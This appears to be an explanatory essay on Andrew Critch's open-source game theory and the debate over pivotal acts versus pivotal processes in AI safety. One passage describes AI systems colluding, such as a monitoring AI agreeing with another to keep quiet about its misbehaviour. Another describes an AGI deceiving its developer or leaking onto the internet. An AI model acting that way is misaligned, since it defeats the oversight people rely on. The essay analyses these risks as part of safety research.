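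Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system in which exchanging the two actions makes no difference. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC's search for a proof that CUPOD cooperates therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's search for a proof that DUPOC defects succeeds. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because no program can exploit DUPOC. So both searches fail, and by default DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of k. The result would need a separate argument in a proof system without this symmetry.

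They also found a mistake in Critch and colleagues' Example 5.3(a), which says that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID with a large k therefore defects against everyone. This also settles Problem 6, since DUPOC and DIMCID must both defect against each other.

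Problem 9 was to find a version of PrudentBot with a limited search. DUPOC cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which helps them survive and lets programs that always defect exploit them. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues built a limited-search version that defects against unconditional cooperators, but they could not determine whether two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

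That depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no contradiction shorter than a given length, which is an unsolved question in logic. This matters because one program may have to prove that another program's search will fail, and such a proof can be longer than the search allows. Problem 5, which pits CUPOD against CIMCIC, has the same difficulty. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. All three outcomes that Critch and colleagues had left open are still possible.

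Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The mistake about DIMCID is a good reason for such checking, since specialists got a simple case wrong even while writing about how misleading these games are.

### Whether such programs would spread

Critch and colleagues expected DUPOC to have a strong effect on any population that contains it, because it rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. In their version of the game, two programs score 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores −1. They started 1,000 simulated populations with random mixtures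 of the eight programs and let those with above-average scores become more common.

All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every one, and in 955 it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and a tit-for-tat program. The outcomes of two matches depend on the unsolved question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption about those outcomes, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. Adding two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, lowered the figure from 100% to 97.5%. The experiment used only a few hand-picked programs, so it shows that DUPOC can spread but not that it usually would.

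They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent that it would cooperate with under full information. At a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative one appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a 50% threshold reached full cooperation at 0.14, or at 0.07 when the information came from similarities in code instead of behaviour, while programs with a 100% threshold needed full transparency.

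### Obstacles in practice

Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is impractically slow. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters. Caspar Oesterheld, who also studies open-source games, argued in 2019 that it is more efficient for a program to run its opponent's code and respond to what the opponent does. Each program sometimes acts without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

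Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the programs' designers know roughly what opponent to expect. Critch and colleagues conceded a trade-off between speed and how much the programs may differ, so some of the fragility of Tennenholtz's program could return. They also conjectured that a smarter search would let DUPOC run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues worked out their outcomes by proof because running the searches was impractical.

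Nobody has calculated how large k must be. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists, but it might be far too large for any real computer to handle. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem for mathematicians and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k that works for two specific programs in a weak proof system.

Transparency is probably a bigger obstacle. DUPOC is a few lines long, while a modern AI system is a huge neural network, and having a copy of one doesn't mean one can prove what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues studied only toy programs and describe the distance to large language models as a major gap. They hope research on the internal workings of neural networks will help close it.

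Even if all this worked, cooperation between two programs might be bad for everyone else, because the payoff table leaves out third parties. For example, if a company uses one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, the two may cooperate by agreeing to keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as collusion of this kind, and suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other. Levine likewise warns that transparent programs could collude against the people they work for in ways that people can't detect. A similar concern lay behind Critch's low ranking of multi-agent research in 2020. His theorems show how AI-run companies might escape a race that none of them wants, but the companies in the Production Web already deal with each other smoothly.

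### From mutual reasoning to ethics

Critch has since applied the same interest to moral questions. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023) he discussed acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. He argued that norms many such reasoners would share matter more than deals between any two of them, though he did not think these norms solved existential safety. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) he imagined a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question, relying only on what they all know, including the pressures that shape successful civilizations. He calls the answer they would converge on the Schelling answer, after Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. One commenter objected that the result depends on the question's wording.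 A civilization that happily robs outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer, but think the question unnaturally combines two others. If asked separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, its members might expect everyone to condemn the first and approve of the second.

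## Why Critch opposes pivotal acts and what he proposes instead

Critch's theorems suggest that AI developers who could verify each other's behaviour might agree to stop racing. Some people in AI safety propose a more drastic plan, in which the first developer to build a safe AGI uses it to stop everyone else. This would be a pivotal act, a large action by a single person, institution or AI system that moves humanity off a dangerous path. Critch has argued publicly against such plans since April 2022. He agrees that humanity needs to change course, but he wants many institutions and states to make the change in parts.

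### The case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the case for pivotal acts in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the processors that AI runs on, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, if all the powerful developers hold back, weaker ones will catch up later, so restraint only delays the danger. Because nobody would survive to correct a fatal mistake, a single careless project would be enough to cause permanent disaster.

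A careful developer with a safe AGI has therefore achieved little unless it also stops careless developers. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which nanomachines find and burn the chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it to give a slight overestimate of how powerful an AGI would have to be to stop anyone else from destroying the world within the next few years.

Yudkowsky considered a gentler option, setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thought this would be nice but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In his view, anything weak enough to be harmless is also too weak to stop every other project, so the developer would have to run a system that could kill everyone and design it so that it doesn't. He considered this so difficult that he would accept an AGI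 able to do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

If Yudkowsky is right that careless developers will follow close behind and that nobody will persuade them all to stop, then refusing to consider a pivotal act is risky, because it leaves everyone's survival dependent on the least careful developer.

### The step Critch rejects

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch took on an argument that he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom told him they weren't joking:

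1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He thinks the third doesn't follow, because a group that has AGI doesn't have to use it to shut down the others itself. Before it gets that far, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help regulate AI.

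One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts aren't committing a fallacy, because they have considered outside help and don't expect to get it. The reader added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. This correction is fair. If nobody else will stop the unsafe projects, the third step is much harder to reject, so Critch's real disagreement is with the unstated assumption that nobody else will.

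Another reader questioned the second step, which Critch and Yudkowsky both accept. The reader suggested that the leading project might use its AGI to make people harder to kill, for example by supplying vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach compromises, but conceded that a project slowed by its own caution might lose its lead before it could do much of this.

### Harm from the plan itself

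Critch also argued that planning a pivotal act does damage even if nobody carries it out. He imagined an institution that intends to shut down every other AGI project through hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats. It would need to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Such people find it hard to collaborate in good faith, so other institutions would stop wanting to help them. As the staff grew, colleagues would know each other less well, and anyone who voiced doubts might look like a traitor. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

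Employees who left would carry news of the plan to other companies. Those companies would race harder to keep some control over the future. Their staff would also fear for their safety, since an attack on the companies' hardware could go wrong and injure people. A plan meant to end the race would therefore add to the competitive pressure that drives the Production Web.

These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch did not give an example of a laboratory that had tried it. The mechanisms are believable, but he did not estimate how much they would raise the risk of extinction.

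Critch supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. People might need them if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He rejects Idea B, that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons, partly because a developer would be relying on its own AGI to design or carry out the attack, and the AGI might be deceiving it.

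### Pivotal processes

Two months later, Critch described his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He quoted Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists and agreed with it, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if stopping every unsafe project takes a dangerous amount of power, no single actor should try to do it.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". It would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch argued that the process is safer because the world changes piece by piece. He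 also thought it more practical, since the participants wouldn't alarm everyone else and no laboratory would have to recruit people who think like villains. He called the coordination very difficult and didn't predict that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds mild only because the description is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Critch had already asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how people might build it. That assumption doesn't answer the question about countries that refuse. Dividing the work among willing states makes the project less threatening to them, but the emitters still have to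 work in countries whose governments refuse.

Commenters also doubted that anyone could build the detector. One, who works on hardware and software systems, said that pulse weapons probably rely on explosives, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile at another country. Another argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down ordinary computers or miss a rogue AI. The same commenter said a precise detector would need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and each update would give an attacker another way in. Neither thought "evidence of a rogue AI" described a definite behaviour that a machine could look for.

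Critch's preference for many actors is connected to a series of posts on what he writes as «boundaries», which he also began in 2022. A boundary, in his sense, is an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. A pivotal act crosses many of these boundaries without permission, while a state that installs emitters on its own territory doesn't do this. Such a state would reach agreement with other states more easily if each could verify what the others were doing, as the programs in Critch's open-source games can.

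Critch suspected that AI companies resist the job of making the whole world safe largely because they sense how many boundaries it would violate. In his experience, it was easier to persuade people to play a part in a pivotal process. A commenter preferred the simpler explanation that companies don't want to sacrifice their profits.

### Which route is likelier to work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Critch had left out the most important comparison. Critch had listed the problems with aiming for a unilateral act, but hadn't argued they were worse than the problem of getting all the major governments to do something effective together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the harm done by the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth said he had counted it. He thought someone aiming to act alone is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed,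 even after other players react.

Wentworth is right that a list of drawbacks can't settle which plan is better, but he gave no calculation for his figure. Another commenter gave a good reason to doubt the figure. Governments would treat a company that melted the world's GPUs as an enemy and then rebuild the chip factories. To prevent this, the company's AI would need to defeat every army or persuade every government, and then more or less run the world. Building an AI that could do all this safely might be no easier than solving alignment completely. Someone replied to agree that melting the GPUs wouldn't be enough, and suggested that AI-written propaganda or long-lasting nanomachines might stop people from replacing them.

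Wentworth also offered the analogy of someone who could release a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought they obviously should, because waiting for official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. The analogy assumes that the virus works as intended, whereas Critch worries about people who wrongly believe that their AGI is safe.

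The blogger Scott Alexander took a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea. But he thought that well-meaning developers who find they have an AI able to destroy all competing projects should perhaps use it, because by then they have learned that rivals are probably close behind and that regulation didn't stop them. He proposed spreading this as a norm, and doubted it would speed up the race, since well-meaning teams would be happy for any other well-meaning team to get there first.

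Alexander's position avoids most of the trouble inside a company, since nobody is hired to carry out a pivotal act, but it doesn't fully avoid the fear outside the company. If careful developers are known to follow this norm, their rivals have to trust their judgement about who counts as well-meaning and whether their AI is safe.

In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, another commenter welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. The commenter argued that if one turns out to be necessary, people who have avoided the subject for years will have to improvise at the last minute. The commenter also worried that adding institutions would slow the most careful project, and gave the example of American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing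 did much more harm.

A critic of this view compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe mostly with many layers of protection, although a heroic team might occasionally prevent a disaster. The comparison works best if AI improves gradually enough for people to add protection as they learn. If one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any before it, they may not have time.

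### Whether governments will act in time

Much of the dispute is about whether people outside the AI companies will act in time once someone shows them the danger. Wentworth doubted they would, citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory proposals but had not banned it. He added that AI would be harder to ban, because everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry depends on making viruses worse. Yudkowsky called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to try getting gain-of-function research banned first.

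The example has since become less one-sided. In *Caring, the problem within*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Simon Wain-Hobson wrote that progress against dangerous research of this kind took 13 years and came unexpectedly, through an executive order from President Trump. He noted that the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. So a government can act on such a danger, but the action took far longer than the two years Yudkowsky allows and didn't cover the world.

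Governments have moved faster on some parts of AI. One commenter observed that the United States had already adopted a costly policy of denying advanced AI chips to China, and said they knew of nothing comparable for gain-of-function research. But a government can restrain a rival's companies much more easily than its own.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, applies to American companies. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026), Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form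 of robust regulation". Competing developers thus agreed to outside scrutiny even under a president who opposes robust regulation, which is modest support for Critch. But voluntary commitments can't force a company to stop a dangerous project, and these don't bind other countries.

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids. As in Idea A, states would hold the means of shutting down AI. The proposal also fits Critch's claim that an intention to dominate provokes others. But it relies on threats between states that may misread each other, and in Critch's flash war scenario such a misreading kills everyone.

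Yudkowsky now puts his hopes in governments. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he called for a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. He wrote that politicians had, in some cases, been much more sensible than he expected. He also argued that unlawful violence could not save the world, because stopping one company or researcher would not stop the others.

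That argument is about people without a superhuman AI, so it doesn't show what a laboratory with one should do. Still, if several great powers set up and enforced such a treaty, they would be carrying out a pivotal process in Critch's sense. Yudkowsky also says what would happen to a country that refused, which Critch left open in his immune system proposal.

### Enmity between the people involved

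Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts, and he based this partly on talking to people there. An outsider can't easily check whether this is still true, because a company that planned to disable its rivals would have good reason to hide the plan.

Yudkowsky has a lower opinion of the companies' leaders. In a public post addressed to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, he wrote that they would discard Hegseth "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doesn't think they would, and he used the post as his main example in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026). He argued that telling groups they are enemies can help make them enemies, even if the speaker is sincere. People who expect a rival to destroy them stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both sides and become more willing to strike first.

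Critch distinguishes enmity from conflict, in which the parties may still be trying hard to find a solution. He suggested that when someone stirs up enmity, people gently object without threatening or shaming that person. He had raised a similar concern in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), where he wrote that AI safety advocates had been very rude to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He held many of them partly responsible for what he saw as a decline in the quality of LeCun's public views on AI risk.

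The main objection, from a commenter, was that enmity is often one-sided. If one group already treats another as an enemy, the second may be worse off for not realising it, and a warning could help it defend itself. Critch agreed that such warnings can be useful but said Yudkowsky wasn't giving one, because he had also been attacking Hegseth's position and so was encouraging hostility on both sides. After rereading the post, the commenter thought Yudkowsky was warning political leaders in general about AI leaders in general.

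A second commenter worried that honesty would suffer. Policymakers often make plans that assume the heads of AI companies can work together. The commenter thought this assumption was false in many cases, citing Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If people keep quiet about hostility between such leaders to avoid making it worse, those plans may fail. This is a particular problem for Critch because a pivotal process depends on knowing which institutions will cooperate. He acknowledged that it is hard to judge when the harm from a hostile statement outweighs the benefits of open discussion.
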